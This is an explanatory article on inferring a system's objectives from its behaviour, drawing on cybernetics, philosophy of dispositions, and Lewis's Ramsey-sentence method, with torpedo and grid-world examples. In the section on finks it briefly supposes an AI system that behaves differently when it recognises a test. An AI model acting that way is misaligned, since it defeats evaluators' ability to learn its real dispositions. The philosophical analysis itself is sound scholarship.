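# Attributing objectives to AI systems from their behaviour across environments

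## What it means to attribute an objective from behaviour

Attributing an objective to a system means saying what the system is trying to bring about. People do this with other people, animals and some machines, usually after watching them for a while. Researchers now do it with AI systems too. The attribution can matter because, according to *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a system that holds on to preferred states and pursues them across contexts can be hard to predict and govern. The question of whether observation alone can justify such an attribution is older than AI and arises even for a homing torpedo.

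Suppose a torpedo with a dummy warhead carries a microphone on each side and turns towards whichever one picks up more propeller noise. A crew launches it at a ship from the north, and it hits. They launch it from the east, across a current, and it hits again. Then they have the ship change course halfway through a run, and the torpedo changes course too. After a few dozen runs, everyone on the crew readily says that the torpedo is trying to hit the ship.

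The torpedo is the *system*. Its *environment* is its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions, since each turn of the rudder changes what the microphones pick up next. Its *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, by which its inputs determine its actions or their probabilities. Here the rule is to turn towards the louder side. The *objective*, or goal, is the state of affairs or quantity that people say the system is trying to bring about or increase. To state an objective, the crew needs at least one *predicate*, a word that applies to some things and not to others, such as "is a ship". Together, the policy π and the environment e determine a course of events, h(π, e), or the probabilities of several. The crew sees only some of these courses of events. An objective G divides them into those that end with the ship struck and those that do not.

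"The torpedo is trying to hit the ship" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the torpedo has behaved as if it were pursuing the ship in the environments on record. A stronger claim is that it will also pursue the ship in untried environments. A third claim is that the torpedo hits the ship *because* it is trying to, meaning that something inside it is responsible for the pursuit. The log of past runs is enough to settle the as-if claim. The prediction also needs an argument for generalizing from the logged environments to others. The causal claim needs still more support, because very different internal mechanisms can produce the same runs.

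The hunting spider *Portia* behaves as if it had planned a route to its prey, but an observer would be wrong to infer a stored plan. The spider appears to scan the terrain before it sets out, then makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reports that experiments found no planning behind this behaviour. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. An observer who inferred a stored plan would presumably make bad forecasts for any terrain where the horizontal lines led somewhere else.

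Okasha suggests that the processes biologists call goal-directed may have nothing in common except how people react to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, holds that once attributing a goal is useful for studying the behaviour, there is no further question about whether the goal is real. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the view that merely appearing to have a goal differs from having a mechanism that stores one, and proposes tests by intervention to tell them apart.

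### Correction, persistence and plasticity

An early and influential behavioural criterion came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to work out where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wrote a short essay about purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and by how that output relates to its input (the outside events that modify the object), deliberately leaving out its internal structure.

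Rosenblueth and colleagues then defined purposeful behaviour in steps. Behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because its movement has no final condition. A gun can serve somebody's purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully. They conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and "operationally largely meaningless".

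In negative feedback, an object's behaviour is controlled by its error, which is the difference between its present state and the goal. For a torpedo that steers towards a ship by sound, the error is the angle between its heading and the ship's bearing, the signal is the difference in loudness between its two microphones, and the correction is a turn that reduces the angle. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this sort. They counted a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the fly to alter it once it has begun.

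An observer can check for correction by moving the ship and seeing whether its heading changes to compensate. But error can only be measured relative to a goal, so the observer has to propose a goal before measuring any error.

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, writing between 1950 and 1979, widened the test from a single correction to the full range of conditions under which a system reaches the same outcome. Tugby's *Teleology*, a 2024 book on goals in nature, explains the two notions they relied on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, at least when those disturbances fall within a certain range.

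Nagel's version is the most formal. It describes the condition of a system S at any time by the states of its parts A, B, C and so on, written (Ax, By, Cz, …). If S is in some state G at time t0, a *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel calls S "directively organised" towards G if its parts respond to any primary variation within a certain range so that S is still in G, or tending towards it, at a later time t1. A further variable represents the environment, so outside disturbances count too. For the torpedo, G is a course that ends at the ship. If a current swings the heading by ten degrees, the torpedo would miss with a fixed rudder, but the rudder moves and the course ends at the ship again. Nagel's own example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys, muscles and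 skin adjust to any excess or shortage. Directive organisation comes in degrees, increasing with the range of variations a system can absorb.

As it stands, this account counts too many things as goal-directed. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, rolls back there after a push in any direction. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a pendulum returning to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, and thinks that people can readily tell which of the two is goal-directed. To exclude cases like the marble, Nagel required the parts of a goal-directed system to be independent of one another, a condition he called orthogonality. If the governor of a steam engine, the whirling arms that control its supply of steam, is disconnected, no law of nature ties the spread of the arms to the speed of the engine. The marble has nothing that can be disconnected in this way, because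 the laws of motion fix the displacing and restoring forces together. Tugby wonders whether it would be simpler to accept the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree. Nagel's condition concerns how the parts fit together, so adopting it brings back the internal structure that the approach began by leaving out.

### A target that is never reached

A system that passes this test has behaved as if it pursued G, which gives some basis for predicting how it will respond to disturbances like those already tried. But the test applies only to outcomes the system brings about, so it has trouble with failure. Lowell Nissen, a critic of the approach, called such theories accounts of trial and success. Tugby's example is a homing missile that misses because its target releases sophisticated decoys. It still seems right to say that the missile's goal was to destroy the target.

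Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that fails through its own feedback. It steers towards a moving light and overshoots when the light changes direction. This produces a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side, and its swings keep widening until it misses the light altogether. They compared it with a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills, but nobody doubts what he is trying to do.

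Sometimes the target does not exist. In Okasha's example, a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. Feedback cannot explain what makes the stream its goal, since a missing stream sends no signals, and it makes little sense to talk of alternative routes to it. The obvious amendment is to drop the requirement that the system succeed, but an observer then needs some other way to tell a system that pursues a goal G and always fails from one that does not pursue G.

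### Behaviour that fits several goals at once

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler, who pressed these objections in 1959 and again in a 1963 book, saw that the amendment creates a new difficulty. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour is equally consistent with its being after a mouse and its being after a bird. *Underdetermination* is the general name for cases where the same evidence fits several incompatible attributions. Tugby's example is his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. The crying alone doesn't show whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby adds that if only patterns of behaviour can make an attribution true, as a strict behaviourist holds, then there is no fact about which of two goals a system had when its behaviour fits both equally well.

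The difficulty remains even when the torpedo succeeds, because the ship it strikes is also the loudest source of propeller noise in the area and the largest piece of steel. As long as these are the same object, even a thousand hits support all three descriptions of the torpedo's goal equally. Douglas Ehring, another critic, imagined a bird of prey that systematically misjudges its attacks and wounds prey it means to kill. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to wounding, so the criterion wrongly identifies wounding as its goal.

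Varying the environment helps if it separates candidate objectives that normally occur together. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. This also brings them some benefit that goes with light, which Wright took to be a steady supply of oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely to be safety from predators. The light and the benefit occur together in sunlight, but an artificial lamp can separate them, and Wright held that experiments with lamps could show that constant light is the goal. Such an experiment decides between light and oxygen, but it doesn't rule out anything else that varies with both the lamp and the sun, such as warmth. Each remaining candidate needs its own experiment.

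### Conditions that alter the system

Defenders of the behavioural approach answer both objections by saying that what the cat *would* have done determines its goal. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have pursued it, and that was true even while the hole stayed empty. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, thinks this is probably the best version of the approach but doubts that it works, because philosophers have already tried to analyse dispositions in the same way and have repeatedly run into counterexamples.

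A disposition is a property, like fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. On the simple analysis, x is disposed to do M under stimulus S if and only if x would do M if it underwent S. In 1994, C. B. Martin argued against this analysis with the example of a live wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink, which shuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but current would not flow on contact, because the contact that was supposed to reveal the property removes it.

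Tugby constructs the same case for the cat. It crouches at the hole, intent on catching a mouse, but if a mouse appeared, the owner would at that moment offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers. "If a mouse appeared, the cat would catch it" is then false, although the cat's goal was to catch a mouse. Nissen came close to this in 1981 with a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. An AI system that behaved differently when it recognised a test would be another example.

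Finks generally work by changing something inside the thing, so in 1997 David Lewis revised the analysis to hold that inner basis steady: if x were to undergo S *and* keep the relevant intrinsic property for long enough, x would do M. The salmon is then no longer a counterexample, because it works by changing the cat. But the revised analysis still fails when something blocks the response without changing the thing itself. A uranium pile above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing the radiation, leaving the uranium unchanged. Philosophers call this kind of interference an antidote. Tugby's corresponding example is a bird of prey that keeps missing the kill because its quarry casts strange shadows that confuse it.

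The conditional can also be true of something that lacks the disposition, which is then called a mimicker. Lewis's example was a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would annoy somebody nearby enough to tear it apart. Scheffler's cat is a parallel case. It would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so a purely conditional analysis counts cream among the goals of its crouching.

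One can try to exclude all this by adding a proviso that the cat would have caught the mouse if no obstacle had intervened. The proviso needs a definition of "obstacle", and a complete list of obstacles would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the catch, the analysis means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of every cat. Requiring that the goal stay the same is no better, as Tugby shows with the example of a dog shut in a cave. The dog paws at the door to get out, but if the door opened, it would feel the freezing air and stay inside. To exclude that case, one must already know that the dog's goal was to leave.

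Koons and Pruss's *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* uses similar cases to argue against defining mental states by conditionals. In one case, a woman wears a bomb that would explode if a certain inner state coincided with a certain input, but the two never coincide. The bomb makes the conditional about what she would do in that event false, yet she still has a mind. Disregarding external causes doesn't solve the problem, because a fatal disease with the same trigger would also make the conditional false. Stipulating that she survives doesn't solve it either. Koons and Pruss imagine a manipulator who would force her back to a script if she began to depart from it, but who never acts because she follows the script of her own accord. His presence makes the usual conditionals about her mind false, even though he does nothing to it.

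All these cases are reasons to reject conditionals as a *definition*, but conditionals work better as evidence. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. A wire that lights a test lamp is almost certainly live, whether or not "live" means "would light a lamp". The crew can reason in the same way about the torpedo, provided they have grounds, independent of the runs themselves, to think that the conditions they impose don't change how it works.

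David Manley and Ryan Wasserman later proposed that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, which allows for some exceptions. Tugby considers this one of the more promising analyses of dispositions, though he notes that it too has been accused of triviality. Applied to objectives, it would mean that a system pursues G if it would reach G in a suitable proportion of environments. A rare electro-fink would then not change whether the system counts as pursuing G. But someone would have to decide which environments to count and how large a proportion is suitable.

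Tugby thinks the conditionals may instead be true because goal-directedness is a real power of the system, directed at its outcome whether or not that outcome ever occurs. It would then be a fact that the cat was after a mouse, but this wouldn't help anyone watching the cat, since a power to catch mice and a power to catch birds can produce the same crouch. Okasha would rather define goal-directedness by an internal state that represents the goal than by behaviour.

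### What "the ship" has to mean

Every version of the criterion requires an observer to compare runs in different environments and judge whether the system reached, or moved towards, the same thing in each. That judgement depends on what the predicate stating the goal means. Suppose that the ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo hits the decoy. The run failed if "the ship" means the steel hull, but succeeded if it means the loudest source of propeller noise. The crew may adopt either reading, but they must apply the same one to every run in the log. Otherwise they could say that even a torpedo with a jammed rudder reached "the ship" every time, by letting the word mean whatever lay at the end of its track.

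If we say that a torpedo's objective is to reach the ship, "the ship" must mean the same thing in every environment we compare, and we must be able to tell what it refers to in each one. This is easy for a steel hull, which people can inspect. It is much harder when the objective is stated in words defined only by causal role, such as "target" defined as "whatever the torpedo corrects its course towards". Under that definition, the target can be the hull in one run and a decoy in another. No run in which the torpedo steers towards something can then be evidence against the claim that it was pursuing its target.

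## Predicates defined only by causal role, and the regress objection

Not every role definition is as untestable as that of the torpedo's "target". Take a *grid world*, a simulated floor plan made of squares, on which a program (the agent) moves one square at a time. It can pick things up, carry them and use them on whatever is in front of it. An observer describes the floor plan with three words:

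- A *key* is whatever opens a door.
- A *door* is whatever a key opens, and it blocks the way to an exit until then.
- An *exit* is whatever the agent can reach once a door is open.

Each of these words is a *role-defined predicate*. It means only that something fills a certain *causal role*, a pattern of causes and effects within a larger system. The thing that fills the role in a particular room is the role's *occupant*. The definitions don't specify the occupant's colour, shape or material, but whether an object opens the door is a fact about the room and doesn't depend on where the agent walks. If the agent spends every run in a corner with a key in plain view, that is evidence that it isn't trying to get one.

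The key is a yellow rod in one room, a plastic card in the next, and in another a four-digit code that the agent reads off a wall and enters at a panel. An observer who described only colours and shapes would have to list a separate goal for each room, and could not predict what the agent would do in a new room where a magnet opened the door. With the role definitions, the observer can say that in every room the agent is trying to get the key and leave.

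Philosophers who define mental states by causal role do so partly for this reason. On this view, pain is whatever state injury causes that in turn causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, allowed that different neural states might fill such a role in different organisms. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes a similar theory of meaning, in which a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's perception, thought and decisions, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. If the agent had an internal symbol for keys, it would mean "key" because of how it guided the agent around doors, both in rooms the agent had visited and in rooms it had not.

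### Wanting a key and wanting the yellow rod

Suppose the key was a yellow rod in each of the first hundred rooms. "The agent wants the key" could then mean that it wants whatever opens the door, or that it wants yellow rods, which have always happened to open the door. Lewis pointed out this kind of ambiguity in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). His example was the name "the physical property detected by means of" an instrument with a certain catalogue number. This might name fluorescence in ultraviolet light, but it would have named something else if the catalogue numbers had been different. Names defined by role generally behave like this, so anyone who discusses other circumstances, including an observer who compares rooms, has to keep track of whether such a name stands for what fills the role here or what fills it there.

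The two readings predict the same behaviour until the role changes hands:

| Room | If the agent wants whatever opens the door | If the agent wants the yellow rod |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow rod opens the door | It fetches the rod | It fetches the rod |
| A blue ball opens the door and the rod opens nothing | It fetches the ball | It fetches the rod |
| Both open the door, and the ball is nearer | It fetches the ball | It fetches the rod |
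| There is no door, and the rod lies in a corner | It ignores the rod | It fetches the rod |

These predictions assume that the agent knows which object opens the door in each room. After a hundred rooms, an agent that wanted to open the door would probably try the rod even in a room where only the ball worked, so an observer would learn very little from its first few moves. The observer would learn more from what it did after the rod failed. An agent that wanted something to open the door with would put the rod down and try the ball, while one that wanted the rod would have no reason to, because it would already have what it wanted.

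Lewis let the causal role decide whether a state counts as a particular belief. Suppose an essential part of the role of the belief that one is in pain is that it never occurs without pain. If the brain state that usually fills this role occurs without pain, Lewis says that it is no longer that belief. By the same reasoning, a yellow rod that opens nothing is no longer a key, even if such rods have opened many doors before.

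### The regress

The definitions of "key", "door" and "exit" depend on one another, so somebody who knew none of the words and looked up "key" would be sent to "door" and then back to "key". The same circularity arises in a dispute in metaphysics. Alexander Bird had defended the view that all basic physical properties are powers, meaning that each consists entirely in a disposition to bring about some further property. E. J. Lowe objected in 2006 that no property would then have a fixed identity, since each would owe its identity to another. *Individuating Powers* (Azzano, 2023) traces the exchange. *Bird on the Regress Argument* (Sider) quotes a 2007 passage in which Bird compares the problem to the view that every word gets its meaning from an explicit definition, so that chains of definitions have to run in circles.

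Applied to words like "key", the regress objection runs as follows:

1. A role-defined predicate has no meaning until the other predicates in its definition have theirs.
2. Every predicate in the vocabulary is role-defined, and its definition contains at least one other predicate from the vocabulary.
3. So the meaning of each predicate depends on the meaning of another, which depends on the meaning of another in turn.
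4. This chain either goes on for ever or comes back to a predicate that is already in it.
5. If it goes on for ever, it contains no predicate that has a meaning independently of the rest. If it comes back, some predicate must have a meaning before it has one.
6. So no predicate in the vocabulary has a meaning.

Lowe explained his objection to circles using two things that are each supposed to fix the other's identity. Neither can do this unless something has already fixed its own. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's joke that two people can't make a living by taking in each other's washing. Azzano observes that Lowe says little more than this, and suggests that he is relying on two assumptions about explanation: nothing explains itself, and if A explains B and B explains C, then A explains C. Together they rule out circles of any length. An endless chain contains no circle, but each member's identity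 still depends on the next, and critics doubt that any member's identity is ever fixed.

Sider restates the argument about properties with an explicit premise that forbids such circles. He notes that this raises the question whether several things could have "reciprocal" or "collective" essences, so that what each one is depends on the others. Lewis had already worked out how something like this can happen with words.

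### Goals through beliefs and beliefs through goals

An observer of the agent faces a more practical circle. What people do depends on their beliefs and desires together, so defining either one in terms of behaviour requires assumptions about the other. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each used this objection against behaviourists, who hoped to define mental states by what people are disposed to do.

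Suppose the agent always picks up either the yellow rod or the blue ball. Let g = +1 if it wants to leave the room and g = −1 if it wants to stay in. Let b = +1 if it believes the rod opens the door and b = −1 if it believes the ball does. An agent that wants to leave picks up the object it believes opens the door, and one that wants to stay picks up the other. It therefore picks up the rod when g × b = +1 and the ball when g × b = −1. Even if the observer sees it pick up the rod a thousand times, the agent may want to leave and believe the rod opens the door, or it may want to stay and believe the ball does. The observer can't determine either g or b without already knowing the other.

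One could conclude from this that "goal" and "belief" have no proper definitions, or only that the observer lacks the evidence to say which goal and belief the agent has. Lewis's method deals with the problem of definition, which is separate from the problem of evidence.

### Defining all the terms at once

Lewis introduces the method with the example of a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Years ago, in the gold fields of Uganda, X was Body's partner. Last week Y and Z met in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The audience has never heard these names and the detective doesn't explain them, but by the end everybody knows what it would take to be X. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people,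 then they are X, Y and Z. The detective could just as well have begun with "There are three people such that" and told the same story.

The same steps work for the room. The observer first conjoins everything in the definitions into a single sentence, K[key, door, exit]:

> The key *opens* the door; the door *blocks* the *agent's* way to the exit until something *opens* it; and the *agent* can *reach* the exit once the door is *open*.

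Replacing the three role-defined words with variables gives a formula, K[x, y, z]. Any three things that satisfy it, in that order, are a *realization* of the theory. In a room where a yellow rod opens a steel panel with a green square behind it, the triple (rod, panel, square) satisfies the formula and (square, rod, panel) doesn't. Putting "there are" in front gives the *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who devised it:

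> ∃x ∃y ∃z: x *opens* y; y *blocks* the *agent's* way to z until something *opens* y; and the *agent* can *reach* z once y is *open*.

"Key", "door" and "exit" no longer appear. The only undefined words left are those in italics and logical and temporal words such as "and" and "until". *How to Define Theoretical Terms* explains that the original theory and its Ramsey sentence imply the same statements in the remaining vocabulary. Somebody who used K to predict which objects would open which others therefore loses no predictions by switching to the Ramsey sentence.

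The definition of "key" adds a requirement of uniqueness:

> key = the x such that, for some y and z, the triple (x, y, z) satisfies K and no other triple does.

"Door" is the corresponding y and "exit" the corresponding z. The definition of "key" now contains neither of the other two words, so nobody has to understand "door" first. The regress objection assumes that meanings must be given one at a time, each after the ones it depends on. Lewis's definitions give all three meanings at once, using only words from outside the circle.

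The original definitions of a key as what opens a door, and of a door as what a key opens, remain correct. Lewis similarly defines "red" as roughly the property that causes sensations of red, and a sensation of red as roughly the state that red things cause. Nobody could learn both terms from Lewis's two definitions alone, but he sees no harm in this, since people can learn their meanings another way.

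We can then deduce what fills the role. The key is whatever uniquely fills it, the yellow rod uniquely fills it, so the key is the yellow rod. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* applies the same reasoning to the inside of a machine. Suppose somebody explains a machine by saying that, in a given state, a certain input moves it into another state and produces a certain output. If an engineer later gives a complete account of the machine's parts, and exactly one set of physical states follows those rules, we can deduce that these are the states the explanation was about.

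### Rooms with two keys, and doors that stick

The uniqueness requirement matters in ordinary cases. Suppose the detective's story were equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis says that people would then be inclined to call the story false and to say that "X" named nobody, because "there is no such thing as the occupant of a doubly occupied role". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed instead that the names stand for the members of some realization, without settling which. Lewis thought this made the choice arbitrary, and he saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope that their theories have only one realization.

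Suppose a room has two locked doors, each with its own key and its own exit. By Lewis's rule, "the key" then names nothing. This is a problem for the observer, because an agent that takes the nearer key and leaves is plainly doing what it did in rooms with one door. The observer can instead say that the agent wants *a* key, where a key is the first member of any triple that satisfies K. This still defines "key" without using "door" or "exit", but it no longer picks out a single object.

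Lewis also allows for theories that are slightly wrong. If the detective gives the time of the trip to the attic as 11:17 when it was 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but it would be absurd to conclude that X doesn't exist. Lewis says the names stand for whatever comes closest to realizing the theory, provided that it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. A door that sticks one time in ten would presumably still count as a door. A panel standing next to a wide gap in the wall is a harder case, because it opens like a door but blocks nothing. Lewis admits that near-realization is hard to analyse, so the observer has to use judgement here.

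### The words that stay undefined

The method needs some vocabulary that people understand before they meet the theory. Lewis calls these words O-terms and points out that "O" does not stand for "observational". Any word that people already understand will do, including mathematical words, "because" and "it is a law that". People can understand a word without being able to analyse it.

This permissiveness matters to anyone who hopes to attribute goals from observation alone. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* warns that a theory may well have several realizations if its O-terms are restricted to an observation language, and it does not pursue that project. Suppose the agent always carries both the rod and the ball to the panel, and the panel always slides away. If the observer may record only what was next to what, then (rod, panel, square) and (ball, panel, square) fit the log equally well.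 An observer who understands the causal word "opens" knows that one of the triples may be wrong and that trying the rod by itself would help to find out, but still has to carry out the trial.

Lewis's account also depends on the O-terms, the old words, keeping their meanings. In 1967 John Winnie announced a proof that no scientific theory can have just one realization. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it affected his account, because it allowed a word such as "bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to unobserved things. He required the O-terms to keep their usual interpretation throughout. If "opens" could mean anything, a hat, a teapot and a cloud might satisfy K. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* distinguishes this account of definition from Lewis's "use story", which concerns what gives expressions their meanings.

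The method also defines belief and desire. Lewis suggests collecting the platitudes that everybody knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements affect one another. Many are of the form "someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus tends to go into certain other states and move in a certain way". Treated as one long theory, these platitudes define belief and desire together, in terms of stimuli, movements and causation. This avoids the objection made by Chisholm and Geach, which is a good argument only against defining either one separately.

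The observer still can't tell from the agent's choices alone whether g and b are both +1 or both −1. The platitudes do help, because they connect beliefs with their causes as well as with behaviour. If the agent has just watched the rod open the panel, it probably believes that the rod is the key, so b = +1. If it then picks up the rod, g = +1 too. But this inference assumes that the agent learns from what it sees roughly as people do.

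### Telling the members of a network apart

Bird could not use Lewis's reply in the same form, because he held that every basic property is a power, which leaves none to play the part of "opens". He turned instead to graph theory, the mathematics of points, called nodes, and the lines between them. As Shackel (2011) describes in *The world as a graph*, Randall Dipert had proposed in 1997 that the concrete world is one large graph, whose nodes differ only in their positions. Bird applied the idea to powers in 2007, with an arrow from each power to the power that is its manifestation.

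The reply depends on *asymmetry*. A graph is symmetric if some rearrangement of its node labels leaves every arrow running between the same labels as before, and asymmetric if no rearrangement does this. In an asymmetric graph, each node has a position that no other node shares, so one can identify it from the pattern alone.

For the room, draw an arrow from the key to the door it opens, and another from the door to the exit it leads to:

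> key → door → exit

No arrow leads to the key, none leads away from the exit, and the door has one arrow in and one out. Any rearrangement of the three would change this pattern, so the chain is asymmetric. If the arrows were plain lines, one could swap "key" and "exit" without changing anything. Shackel notes that no graph of plain lines with two to five nodes is asymmetric, but that three nodes are enough with arrows.

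Now suppose a *ping* is whatever causes a pong, and a *pong* is whatever causes a ping. Swapping the two words leaves both causal arrows unchanged. Lowe objects to cases where two things are each supposed to settle what the other is, and his objection is justified here. Lewis's method gives the same result. If a pair of different objects satisfies the theory, the same pair in reverse order does too, so the theory never has just one realization and "ping" names nothing.

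Circles don't always cause this trouble. If the door locks again whenever the agent reaches the exit, an added arrow from the exit back to the door creates a circle. The three nodes still differ, because no arrow leads to the key, one leads to the exit and two lead to the door. If reaching the exit produced a new key instead, the arrows would form a ring, and moving every label one place round would leave the pattern unchanged. The trouble depends on whether the pattern is symmetric, so the objection doesn't apply to all circles.

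Removing one member of a network can make others indistinguishable. In the version where the door locks again, removing the key leaves the door and the exit each leading to the other, so the pattern no longer distinguishes them. David Oderberg raised a similar problem for Dipert and Bird, arguing that the loss of a few nodes or properties could destroy an entire world. Shackel replies that, in Dipert's case, nodes that became indistinguishable might merge instead. An observer of the agent can avoid the problem by taking the meaning of "door" from the whole network, worked out over many rooms, and keeping that meaning when a particular room has no key.

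Philosophers disagree about how much asymmetry explains. Busse (2021), in *Asymmetry cannot solve the circularity/regress problem of property structuralism*, shows that part of Bird's claim can be proved rigorously. The pattern of an asymmetric graph settles how many different members it has and gives each a unique role. But Busse denies that this explains what any member *is*. He also doubts that asymmetry is necessary, since the numbers i and −i are arguably distinct although they have the same role as square roots of −1. Ingthorsson (2015), in *The Regress of Pure Powers Revisited*, also argues that Bird fails to answer the regress. Tugby objects that a structure of powers seems to depend on the powers in it, so it can hardly be what makes each of them the power it is. Azzano thinks the critics exaggerate. They assume, following Lowe, that one object makes another the object it is. Azzano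 argues that the charges of circularity can be answered if one *fact* instead explains another.

An observer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because nobody requires "opens", "blocks" and "reaches" to be defined by their causal roles. As long as the observer understands these words and applies them consistently in every room, "the agent is trying to get the key" has a meaning, and the agent's runs can be evidence for or against it. The regress objection therefore doesn't give a reason to reject such attributions. Only an observer who insisted on defining every word by its role, including "opens", would have to rely on the arrows alone.

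Such an observer could still tell the key from the door and the door from the exit. But the same pattern of arrows would fit a password that unlocks an account that leads to a bank balance, so the pattern alone doesn't determine whether the network is about the room.

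## The grounding objection, and an economy that fits the description of a mind

The *grounding objection* is that even a complete network of role definitions may not determine which things in the world it is about. Someone can raise this objection and still accept that Lewis's method properly defines every word in the network.

The classic statement of the objection concerns physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the *structure* of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a sheet of dots on which a line joins each pair of acquaintances. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that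 such knowledge amounts to almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members has any structure you like.

### A teapot, a coin, a shoe and a candle

Take these four objects, and the pattern

> agent → key → door → exit

in which each arrow stands for a relation R that nobody has specified. Russell had defined a relation as the set of all groups of things that satisfy some condition, so any list of ordered pairs will do. We can simply choose

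> R = {(teapot, coin), (coin, shoe), (shoe, candle)}

and the four objects have the pattern, with the teapot as the agent and the candle as the exit. If somebody asks instead for a pattern in which one thing has an arrow to each of the others, we choose (teapot, coin), (teapot, shoe) and (teapot, candle). Four objects form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, and each pair is either in R or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations to choose from. They include every pattern that arrows of one kind can form among four things. "There is a relation R that gives these things such and such a structure" therefore tells us only how many things there are.

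The general proof works the same way. Suppose a structure consists of a set D and a relation R on D, and X is any collection with at least as many members as D. We can assign each d in D a different member of X, φ(d), and define a new relation on X that holds between φ(d₁) and φ(d₂) exactly when R holds between d₁ and d₂. Under this new relation, the chosen members of X have the same structure as D under R.

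Refusing to count a mere list of pairs as a relation makes no difference once the things in the pairs have names. Newman called such relations "fictitious", meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He named four events a, α, β and γ, and looked for a relation that connects a to each of the others and connects nothing else. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is trivial but not fictitious. Russell's defender would then have to insist on an *important* relation, but Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as one of the basic, unanalysable features of the world.

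Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman in April 1928, writing that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself" and that he had never really meant that structure was all we know. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the original view. On the first, we know only that *some* relations or other make a theory true, which amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure, so it tells us how the relations between things are structured, which is far from trivial. Newman allowed that statements about the structure produced by a given, definite relation can be important.

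The Ramsey sentence for the room is such a statement, because it keeps the words "opens", "blocks" and "reach". If the observer also replaces those words with variables, the sentence is true of any room with enough things in it.

### Keeping the words for what one can see

Most observers would probably keep ordinary words for what they can see and use roles only for what they can't see, such as an agent's goals. Suppose that in five runs the agent fetches the yellow rod on runs 1, 2 and 4 and ignores it on the other two. The observer proposes that the agent has an inner property, wanting the rod, on exactly the runs when it fetches the rod. The Ramsey sentence of this small theory is "there is a property W such that the agent fetches the rod on exactly those runs when its inner state has W".

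If the agent was in a different inner state on each run, h₁ to h₅, we can let W be the property of being h₁, h₂ or h₄. The sentence is then true, and a suitable W would have existed whatever the agent had done.

Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, drew this conclusion about scientific theories in general. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, they argued, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of mathematics, given the right number of objects. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, made the claim exact in 2004. He divides the world into observable and unobservable things. He then replaces every word that applies to unobservable things with a variable, including words for relations between the two kinds. The resulting Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model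 (a set of things and relations that makes it true) that meets two conditions:

- The observable part of the model has exactly the structure of the observable part of the world.
- The model has as many unobservable things as the world does.

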